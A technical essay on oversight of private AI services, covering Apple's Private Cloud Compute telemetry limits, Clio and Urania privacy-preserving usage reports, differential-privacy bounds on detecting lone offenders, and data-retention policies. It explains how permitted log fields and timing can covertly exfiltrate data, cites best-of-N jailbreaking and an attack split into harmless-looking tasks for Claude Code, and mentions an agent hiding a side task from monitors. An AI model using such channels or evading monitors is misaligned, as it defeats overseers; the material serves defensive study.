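The stateless rule has loosened slightly as the service has grown. The table of contents of Apple's security guide, in a copy ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, lists an agent that holds a conversation over one connection and keeps a limited amount of state between requests. A monitor running inside the node could in principle use that state to judge a whole conversation.

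### The log filter

On an ordinary server, any program can write any text to a log, and an error message may accidentally include the user's prompt. PCC nodes have no general-purpose logging. Logs and metrics can leave a node only if Apple has specified them in advance, given them a fixed structure, and put them through several layers of review.

A program called splunkloggingd enforces the fixed list for logs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes it as a filter on what a node can emit, meant to prevent accidental disclosure, and announces the release of its source code. A few months earlier, *PCC*, a review of the original announcement by the security company Trail of Bits, had pointed out that nobody could fully judge the logs without knowing exactly which fields they contain.

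NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, guidance for companies running confidential AI services, lists the telemetry an operator needs. The list includes signals about health, capacity, failures and attestation, along with measurements of processors, memory and network cards. Operators don't need prompts, responses, keys or model weights.

Google documents a similar filter in more detail for Encrypted Zone, a toolkit for developers who want to run programs on confidential data. The filter works in four steps:

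1. The program produces metrics while it handles a request.
2. A separate component, the enforcer, intercepts them before they leave the enclave.
3. The enforcer compares them with a written policy and removes every metric name that the policy doesn't list, along with any attribute outside a small set of permitted values.
4. Whatever remains goes to the operator's logging system.

Such a policy could allow a counter labelled with one of five error types but not one labelled with free text. The developer preview has a large gap, though, because programs can still print to standard output and standard error, the two text streams that most software uses, and these bypass the enforcer. A hostile program could use them to print the prompt. Google plans either to disable the streams in the production version or to require an emergency procedure that leaves a visible record.

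Apple describes its log filter as protection against accidental disclosure, while Google's is meant to stop a compromised program from exfiltrating data. A list of permitted fields is much better at preventing accidental disclosure than exfiltration. It blocks a prompt that a programmer tries to log by mistake, but a hostile program can encode the prompt in the permitted numbers.

### Permitted fields and bits

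A list of fields specifies what kind of information may leave, but it doesn't limit the amount unless it also limits the values each field can take and how often the node sends them. Suppose a node sends one report a minute with four harmless-looking numbers: requests served, errors, average response time and memory in use. Each report also has a timestamp, and the node can choose when in the minute to send the report.

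If each number is a 32-bit counter, the four can carry 128 bits. A timestamp accurate to a millisecond has 60,000 possible values within the minute, which adds log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits. The total is about 144 bits per report, which is 48 times as much as the hospital's alert and enough to contain a 128-bit encryption key.

The designer can reduce this by narrowing the ranges. In the middle row below, requests can take 1,000 values, errors 100, response time 10,000 and memory 101. In the last row, each number becomes one of five bands, from "very low" to "very high", and the report goes out on the hour.

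| Design of the report | Bits per report | Bits per day | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 32-bit counters, every minute, free timing | 143.9 | 207,000 | 1 minute |
| Four numbers in realistic ranges, every minute, free timing | 52.4 | 75,500 | 3 minutes |
| Four numbers in five bands, hourly, fixed timing | 9.3 | 223 | 14 hours |

All three designs have the same four fields, but their daily limits differ by a factor of more than 900. The limits are per node, so an intruder who controlled 1,000 nodes could send 1,000 times as much.

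The limits assume that the sender can choose every value. If a trusted component counted the requests itself, a hostile program would have less freedom, although it could still change the numbers by causing errors or slowing its replies. Google's rule about attributes helps with labels, but the rules it describes cover only the names and attributes of metrics, not the numbers. To get a limit in bits, a designer would also have to fix the range, rounding and timing of each number.

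Honest telemetry normally reveals far less than these limits allow, since an average over thousands of requests reveals little about any one request. Precise timestamps are riskier. If a log records an error at 3:04:17.250 a.m. and the relay forwarded only one person's request at that moment, anyone who sees both the log and the relay's records can connect the error to that person's address.

Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because it identifies a program without describing how it behaves. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with two programs that process photographs. Both were on the approved list, passed the same attestation checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept a gradient, the set of numbers that training uses to adjust a model. The experiment was prompted by a PCC feature that turns raw camera data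 into authenticated images, but Husain and Nguyen built it on their own computers and don't claim that Apple keeps gradients.

A gradient may look like a technical by-product, but it can contain the whole input. Take a neuron that computes z = w·x + b from an input x, and let L be the error that training tries to reduce. Then

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

so dividing the first by the second gives back x, provided the second isn't zero. From about 48 kilobytes of retained gradient, Husain and Nguyen recovered the 64 × 64 image that had gone into the model, with a largest error of 0.00000006 per pixel.

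At the rates in the table, a program that has kept such data would need about two days to get 48 kilobytes out of the node in the first design, five days in the second and nearly five years in the third. PCC would make the slower leaks even harder, because a node periodically recycles the memory that handles user data and discards its storage keys at every restart.

### What the telemetry can and can't detect

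Counters and error logs are good for finding faults, such as a crashing program, an overloaded node or a server that fails attestation. They can also reveal some attacks on the service itself, since an attempt to break into a program often crashes it first, and a flood of automated requests raises the load.

These metrics are nearly useless for detecting harm that is visible only in the text. Summarising a gardening article and summarising a recipe for a nerve agent can take the same time and the same amount of memory. If the telemetry has the same distribution in both cases, the total variation distance is zero, and a monitor that receives only this telemetry can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

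Trail of Bits warned that metrics chosen for keeping servers running may also fail to show gradual failures of the model, such as distribution drift. In distribution drift, users' inputs stop resembling the model's training data and its answers get worse.

More detailed telemetry would help an overseer somewhat, but it would also disclose more. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) put thousands of exam questions to PCC's model. The median request took 22 seconds when the model got stuck in an endless reasoning loop and 3 seconds when it returned no answer. Loops were among the typical failures on engineering, physics and chemistry questions. A log of how long each request took would therefore give an overseer, and anyone else who could read it, a weak hint about the request's subject.

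A filter for harmful content can run inside the node and refuse dangerous requests without sending anything out. Apple would learn of these attempts only if the filter's decisions were one of the permitted fields. A daily count of refusals would show that a problem existed without identifying who made the requests.

Apple also limits what people can ask for. When Dittmar and colleagues studied PCC, it served specific features such as summaries and suggested replies, with no general chat window and no access for other companies' apps. The researchers got around these limits by switching off two security protections on a Mac and building a chatbot that sent PCC whatever they typed. Restrictions on the user's own device can stop casual misuse, but they are weak against someone willing to modify the device.

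The stakes of misuse were modest while the model's abilities were limited. On a test of general knowledge, Dittmar and colleagues found it 17 to 23% behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In June 2026, Apple announced new models in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, built with Google's technology, that can use tools and handle complex reasoning. The most demanding tasks run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres under the same five requirements, with some protections phased in over the summer. People can gain more by misusing a more capable model, and under these requirements Apple can see no more of what they do than before.

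### Limits on use through tokens

Dittmar and colleagues found abuse controls that work by counting requests. Before a device can use PCC, an identity service checks that it is eligible and issues a long-lived token. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets other servers verify this token without learning whom it belongs to. The device exchanges the long-lived token for batches of one-time tokens and uses these for its requests. Apple can limit how many one-time tokens it hands out and can block a long-lived token, without reading any request.

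The researchers ran into these limits while testing the model. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A separate check sometimes disabled a token for one or two months after as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day, so the researchers suspected that Apple periodically scans for heavy use. But a single device could collect six long-lived tokens before Apple stopped issuing more, so in principle it could make about 6,000 requests in a day. The servers also accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. The researchers kept their tests going from December 2025 to early March 2026 by pooling tokens from several devices.

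PCC leaves room for controls based on content. Each device includes its long-lived token inside the encrypted request, where the node can read it, so that Apple can later add a way to act on abuse. Apple had not built this at the time of the study. A classifier in the node could report the token of an abusive device, and Apple could then block the device without seeing the request or learning the owner's name.

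Such a report would be a new oversight channel and would itself leak information. If a node handles requests under 1,000 different tokens in an hour and may report one of them or none, its choice can carry log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits. The reports would also need a better check on the tokens, because Dittmar and colleagues found that nodes accepted long-lived tokens with invalid signatures. An abuser could have substituted a false token and escaped the block.

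### What outside reviewers examined

The signature check is in the source code that Apple published, but it appeared to be switched off on the production servers. Reading the log filter's code, likewise, may not show how the filter behaves in production. Researchers can't rebuild Apple's programs from the published source to confirm that the two match, so they have to analyse the finished programs. Apple promises to publish these within 90 days of adding a release to its public log, so a change to the permitted fields could be in use for weeks before outsiders can inspect it.

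*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes counting a published description of a log's format as evidence of its design, and only a record of actual logs as evidence of what the system emitted. The paper assesses PCC and three other products using public documents. It gives all four level 1 on a scale from 0 to 3 for limiting the data they use, which requires only a declared boundary or a broad policy.

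Apple also commissions outside audits. The report for the year to April 2026 covers how Apple prepares new servers, checking each one's hardware and software before issuing the certificate that lets it receive requests. The auditor concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective, but gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services that run on the servers. The audit is therefore evidence that the servers are genuine, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could detect misuse of the model.

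Apple also pays outsiders for finding leaks. In 2024 it offered up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure caused by a faulty configuration, and up to $250,000 for a remote attack that gets a user's request data out of the protected system.

### Similar services from Meta and Google

Meta and Google have built systems on the same general plan as Apple's. WhatsApp uses Meta's Private Processing for features such as message summaries, and Google's Private AI Compute serves AI features on Pixel phones. Both run models in attested, hardware-protected environments and route requests through relays that hide the user's address. Both also control access much as Apple does, with anonymous credentials that show a request comes from a legitimate user or app without revealing which one. These credentials can keep out unauthorised clients, but they do not show whether an authorised user is asking for something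 harmful. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, note that the security firm NCC Group has done a limited-scope review of Private AI Compute.

### The size and timing of encrypted responses

Even if the telemetry were empty, the service would have to send its answers to users. Chatbots usually stream a reply a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still see the size of each packet and the time between packets, much as with keystrokes sent over a remote login.

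Microsoft's 2025 study *Whisper Leak* trained classifiers on these patterns for 28 language models. For many models, the classifiers could tell conversations about a chosen sensitive topic from other conversations almost perfectly, without decrypting anything. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random amounts of padding to their streamed replies. The study found that padding, grouping several words into each packet and inserting dummy packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

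In a system like PCC, the relay is well placed to attempt this, since it knows the user's address and forwards the encrypted traffic. The node could defend against it by sending packets of equal size at a fixed pace, so that only the total length of the reply would vary. If it also rounded that length up to one of eight values, an eavesdropper could learn at most 3 bits from each reply, though replies would carry extra data and arrive more slowly.

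## Clio and Urania: learning about misuse from aggregate reports

Apple's counters miss misuse that is visible only in the text of requests. A program can instead read every conversation and release only a description of what large groups of conversations have in common. Anthropic built such a system, called Clio, to study how people use its Claude models. Researchers at Google then built Urania, which produces a similar report with a differential privacy guarantee.

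Anthropic stores the conversations that Clio reads, and a few authorised employees can open them. Access rules, not hardware, therefore confine the conversations. The oversight channel is the report that leaves this restricted environment.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a series of steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user is asking for. The answer is at most two sentences long, and the model has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
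2. An embedding model converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It sees 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, again with instructions to leave out private information.
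5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49. Nobody has to specify in advance what to look for, which is a large advantage over a fixed list of log fields.

However, the descriptions are free text, so a dishonest model could fit up to 1,800 bits into a 300-character description, at 6 bits per character. Tamkin and colleagues thought a formal guarantee would be hard to apply to such rich text, so they relied on several imperfect safeguards and tested the result.

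### Accuracy and privacy tests

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics, Clio put 94% under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Part of the drop may come from the test data, because some of the harmful topics overlapped and the model that wrote the conversations tended to be evasive. Both tests had roughly a thousand conversations per topic, so they don't show how Clio handles a topic that comes up three times in a million.

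A model rated the privacy of 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations failed, scoring 1 or 2. After the first step, about 1.5% failed, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

The pass mark is fairly lenient. A score of 3 means the details narrow the author down to a few thousand people. That protects the author well against a stranger, but much less against a colleague or relative who already knows a few facts about them.

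### What Clio found in safety work

Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Another cluster contained many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and a third finding led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some operations that a search for identical text would have missed because their wording varied.

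Anthropic also ran Clio when it didn't know what to expect, such as after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign material, which its policies prohibit.

Clio also helped find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to likely errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, questions about network programming, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained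 role-play on sensitive themes. The concern scores also came from a model, but they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations.

An overseer can make this kind of correction from aggregate data alone, but banning the spammers required identifying their accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Designated reviewers can then read the flagged conversations. The version of Clio that caught the spammers was therefore different from the one that did well in the privacy test.

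Even without the size limits, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

### Clio since 2024

Anthropic has since renamed Clio as Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only aggregated results. Some clusters revealed misuse, and Anthropic shares such findings with its safety team in aggregate form. It also gave the researchers most of these findings, but withheld details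 of how users had bypassed its safeguards.

The reports are better at suggesting what to investigate than at measuring how common a behaviour is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions often overstate harm, partly because the prompts ask for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. For example, a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how often something happens.

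Anthropic also gave the clusters from the pilot to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will improve privacy but also hide larger groups of abusers.

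In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger adversary, who can add their own conversations to the data. They built a local copy of Clio and mixed invented medical conversations into 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The adversary knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to infer the disease. An informed guess was right 22% of the time without Clio's output and 39% of the time with output from a copy running on Claude models. An adversary who answered only when confident did so in 17% of cases and was right every time.

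Larger datasets gave better protection. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the adversary could confidently name the disease in only 2% of cases, but in those cases it was always right. Clio's privacy check did not help. Across four families of models, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a patient's disease, and the checking model rejected none of them. It often reasoned that age, gender and a common illness don't identify anyone, which is true only if the reader knows nothing else about the patient.

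Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. An outsider learns the sampling period only after a study is over, and planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic and then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn about a study beforehand, and that malicious users reportedly already send huge numbers of conversations. The Imperial team worked from clusters that Anthropic had already produced, so their audit doesn't show whether such attacks are practical.

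### Urania and where it spends ε

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the models didn't. (Kairouz is an author of both this paper and the attack on Clio.) Urania adds noise at each point where information about the conversations passes to a later stage:

| Stage | What it produces | ε in the tests |
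|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | About 200 permitted keywords, chosen from the conversations | 1 |
| Clustering | The centre of each cluster | 2 to 10 |
| Cluster sizes | A noisy size for each cluster, so that Urania can skip small ones | 1 |
| Keyword counts | A noisy histogram of the keywords in each cluster | 1 to 5 |
| Description | A title and summary that a model writes from the top keywords | 0 |

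To build the histogram, a language model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation. One conversation can therefore change five counts by 1 each, so the noise on each count has to be five times larger than it would be with one keyword. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the histograms for all the clusters together use no more of the privacy budget than a single histogram would.

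The model that writes the final description sees only the keywords, so it can't reveal anything else about the conversations, even if it ignores its instructions. This last stage therefore adds no privacy loss. The short vocabulary also limits how much the description can reveal. If five keywords describe each cluster, there are about 2.5 billion possible combinations, so the description carries at most about 31 bits about the conversations, compared with up to 1,800 for free text.

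### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio that had no formal privacy protection. They ran both on the same public dataset of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's report. The totals below are sums across the stages in the table above.

| Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability | Share of topics recovered |
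|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. None of the settings comes close to the ε of around 1 that Steinke suggests, and the one that recovers most of the topics guarantees very little privacy.

A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to those from the copy of Clio in 62 to 70% of comparisons. However, when a model scored each kind separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, so the judge may have been choosing between bad summaries. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

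A label that vague would hide most misuse. An overseer could add words for known dangers to the vocabulary, which wouldn't use up any ε as long as the words didn't come from the private conversations. But the overseer would then have to know what to look for, which Clio was designed to avoid.

The guarantee bounds the worst case, and real attacks may achieve much less. To check, Liu and colleagues ran both systems 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations, with one sensitive medical conversation present in half the runs. They tried to tell from the summaries whether that conversation was included. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random run with the conversation than to a random run without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The attack's AUC was 0.53 against Urania, at ε = 21, and 0.58 against the simplified Clio.

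This is weak evidence that Urania is safer. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically shifts an AUC by about 0.04, so the two systems may not differ. The attack was also simple. Annamalai and colleagues got clearer results when they used their own attack on a version of Urania running on Claude models. The adversary's confident answers were right 65% of the time at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise evidently helps, even at values of ε where the formal guarantee gives almost no protection.

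Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, not people. If someone has 20 conversations in the data, the ε for that person is up to 20 times as large.

### Apple's noisy polling

Urania's operator holds the original conversations and adds noise to the results, whereas Apple adds noise on users' devices, before any data reaches its servers. To learn what people ask for when they create custom emoji, Apple polls a random selection of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics, asking whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. Each device sends either the true answer or a randomly chosen one. Apple can't rely on any single answer, but it can identify popular fragments from the combined answers.

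Apple sets the noise level so that hundreds of people must use a term before it becomes discoverable. Its description of the system does not give a value for ε.

Adding noise on the device means users don't have to trust the operator, but it makes rare behaviour much harder to detect. In the simplest version, each device answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. With a million devices, the estimated number of devices whose true answer is yes has a standard error of about 960. An operator who held the real answers could publish the count with the same ε and a typical error of 1.4.

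The method hides rare prompts, which is no great loss when choosing which emoji requests to test. It would make a poor safety monitor, though, because a monitor needs to catch rare misuse, and anyone misusing the service could decline to share analytics.

### Why differential privacy hides a lone offender

Clio's minimum cluster sizes, Urania's noise and Apple's polling all make individuals hard to see, including those doing something dangerous. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is for differential privacy.

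Take a monitor that reads every user's conversations and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let α be its false-positive rate, meaning here the chance of an alarm when all the users are innocent. Now add one offender. The two sets of data differ by one person, so if the monitor is (ε, δ)-differentially private for each user, the definition applies directly to the event "alarm":

Pr[alarm with one offender] ≤ e^ε · α + δ

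With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a negligible δ, the chance of catching the offender is at most 0.027%. Neither a better classifier nor a better analysis of the report can raise that limit.

Groups are easier to detect. Adding k offenders one at a time applies the inequality k times:

Pr[alarm with k offenders] ≤ e^(kε) · α + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If δ is negligible, 90% detection requires e^(kε) to be at least 9,000, so kε must be at least 9.1. With ε = 1, that takes ten accounts. With nine accounts, detection can reach at most 81%, and a δ of one in a million would raise that limit by less than half a percentage point.

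A simple monitor gets close to this limit. It counts the accounts that a classifier has identified as offenders, adds random noise and raises the alarm if the result is nine or more. For ε = 1, the noise is a whole number z with probability proportional to e^(−|z|). If the classifier never makes a mistake, the results are:

| Offending accounts | Upper limit on detection | Detection by the noisy count |
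|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% (the false-positive rate) | 0.009% |
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.025% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 30% | 27% |
| 9 | 81% | 73% |
| 10 | No useful limit | 90% |

A private report can therefore work well against a spam network with hundreds of accounts, but it is almost useless against one person seeking help with a biological weapon, who needs only one account.

An ε of 9.1 would raise the limit for a single offender to 90%, but it would also let a report change the probability of some conclusion about any innocent user by a factor of 9,000. Waiting has the same drawback, because ten daily reports with ε = 1 each may together reveal one persistent offender only by raising the total ε to 10 for everyone.

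Urania's settings fall on both sides of this line. At a total ε of 5, the chance of detecting one bad conversation is at most 1.5%, and at 8 it is at most 30%. At 14 and above, the formula no longer rules out reliable detection, although Urania would probably still miss the conversation because it skips small clusters. Since the guarantee is per conversation, ten abusive conversations from one account are as easy to detect as one each from ten accounts. Someone who sends hundreds of abusive requests may show up in the reports, but a patient who has hundreds of conversations about one illness is just as exposed.

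Clio has no such formula, but a minimum cluster size has a similar effect. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a group of 49 abusers would not get a cluster of its own.

### Privacy only for people who are not targets

The limit arises because differential privacy gives an offender the same protection as everyone else. In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) argue that this isn't always appropriate, and give terrorism and epidemics as examples. They divide the population into targets and protected people. Their definition uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but applies it only to datasets that differ in one protected person's data. The output can depend arbitrarily strongly on what the targets do, so the limit on detection disappears.

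Their own algorithm searches a network of contacts, such as phone records. The investigators start from one known target and can find out whether any other person is a target, but only at a cost, such as surveillance or a medical test. The search alternates between two activities:

- It checks the contacts of known targets, then the contacts of any new targets, until it has found the whole connected group. This costs no privacy, because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets, which have no protection.
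- It looks for a new group by scoring everyone else on how close they are to the known targets, adding Laplace noise to the scores and checking people in that order. Each new group costs ε, so finding k groups costs (k − 1)ε in total.

Kearns and colleagues tried this on a network of 235,710 film actors, in which two actors were linked if they had appeared in the same film. The targets were chosen artificially, and the search used an ε of 0.05 for each new group. When most of the targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as a search without noise, and any protected person's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.17. The noise reduced the number of targets found more when they were spread over several medium-sized groups. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets.

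A sealed AI server could use a simpler method that Kearns and colleagues mention but reject, which is to investigate everyone and publish the targets. Protected people then get perfect privacy under this definition, with ε = 0, because the list doesn't depend on their contacts. Kearns and colleagues object that investigating a whole population is expensive and may be indefensible. Inside a sealed server, a classifier can read every conversation cheaply, so most of the expense goes away, and no human sees the innocent conversations. Some people will still object to having a machine search all their conversations.

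The guarantee also depends on the check always being right, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a server has a million users, of whom 100 are offenders, and a classifier that catches 90% of offenders and flags 1 in 10,000 innocent users. It would report 90 offenders and about 100 innocent people. The guarantee fails for those innocent people, because their own data put them on the list.

The definition also doesn't protect the fact that someone is a target. That may be acceptable for terrorists, but in an epidemic the targets are sick people who have done nothing wrong. Whoever chooses the target categories decides who has privacy. If an overseer extended them from people building weapons to include people organising a strike, the strikers would lose all protection, but the reported ε would stay the same.

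Private anomaly detection has the same difficulty, because an anomaly is a record that few others resemble, and ordinary differential privacy hides any single record. An overseer could promise privacy only to people whose behaviour is common. It would then need no list of offences and might catch new kinds of misuse. But this would remove protection from people such as patients with rare diseases and speakers of minority languages, whom Clio's minimum cluster sizes help to protect.

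## Zero data retention and misuse spread over many requests

Private aggregate reports rarely reveal a lone offender, so AI providers also check each customer's traffic separately. Many business customers have contracts for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing each request. The provider's software can still check and refuse a request during processing, but it can't compare the request with the same customer's earlier ones.

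In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided that such checks were too weak for their most capable models. In June, Anthropic began keeping these models' conversations for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention contracts. In August, OpenAI announced that it would leave the conversations with the customer and receive only a short alert. By September, Anthropic was also planning to let customers hold the conversations.

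### What checks on single requests miss

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many honest security engineers ask one of these questions, but fewer ask both.

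A history helps because evidence from separate questions accumulates. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of the attacker's questions is four times as common among attackers as among honest customers. After one such question, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 4 in 100,000, far too low to act on. If the questions are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, so ten of them multiply the odds by about a million and raise the chance to 91%. Real questions aren't independent, since an engineer who asks about a weakness will often ask about remote access next, so ten of them would give weaker evidence than this.

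Repeated rewording is easier to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries the same forbidden request in hundreds of slightly different wordings because one success is enough. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tries 500 has a 92% chance of at least one success. The successful attempt has, by definition, got past the filter, but hundreds of refusals of nearly identical prompts would be hard to miss.

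The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

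The campaign is good evidence that dangerous work can look innocent when it is split into pieces. It is weaker evidence against ZDR, because Anthropic caught the attackers months before it changed the rules for ZDR customers. An operation that sends thousands of requests is also easier to notice than one that sends ten.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on attacks of this kind. They took 582 harmful tasks, each already split into 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests, and had a language model play out the conversations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions, instead of the messages sent to it, reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But all the monitors were poor at timing, and their first flags often came before the agent's first harmful step or after the attack was complete.

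The 0.95 doesn't show how much worse these monitors would have done with one request at a time. Each attack also took place in a single conversation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic worry about attacks spread over several conversations and accounts. Their announcements give no detection rates, with or without a stored history, so they don't show how much the extra data improves safety.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help it catch misuse. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several changes to a program. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

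Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system must remember something to detect behaviour over time. Both companies chose designs that keep the text, but a system could remember very little. In the calculation above, a provider could delete every question and keep one running score per account, and after ten questions the score would give the same 91%. For repeated rewording, a count of refusals might be enough. But a score can't show whether two questions concern the same company's software, and once the questions are deleted, nobody can recalculate it to look for a new pattern.

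### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use. Customers with ZDR contracts had to turn on retention to use either model. So did those who bought the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where the stored data stays with the cloud company.

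Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations. If an automated check flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to be kept. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

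Anthropic has argued that it must store data for a meaningful period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company has never argued for 30 days in particular. A patient attacker could wait out any fixed period. If data were stored for 30 days, an attacker who sent one request every 31 days could complete a seven-part attack without two parts ever being in storage at once, though it would take six months.

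The rule was less unusual than the reaction to it suggested. OpenAI also keeps logs of its business customers' traffic for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, and customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention. Anthropic applied this normal industry practice to customers who had negotiated an exemption from it.

### Two designs that leave the conversations with the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that automated systems will look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. When the systems find a risk, the customer will receive a full alert. OpenAI will receive only the risk's category and severity, which it will use to decide whether to act against the account.

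OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's guide for customers, explains how the storage works:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier.
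4. OpenAI keeps an index of the records and where they are, but no copy.

If the customer adds its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the records.

This design seems to store less than Anthropic's rule, because it keeps no record of an interaction unless the classifier or the sampling rule selects it. Suppose the classifier finds nothing wrong with any part of a seven-part attack, and the sampling rule selects 5% of interactions at random. The chance that at least two parts are stored is then 4.4%. An attack with 1,000 requests would leave about 50 records. Sampling therefore works far better against large campaigns than against short, careful ones, unless the classifier refers requests that are only slightly suspicious.

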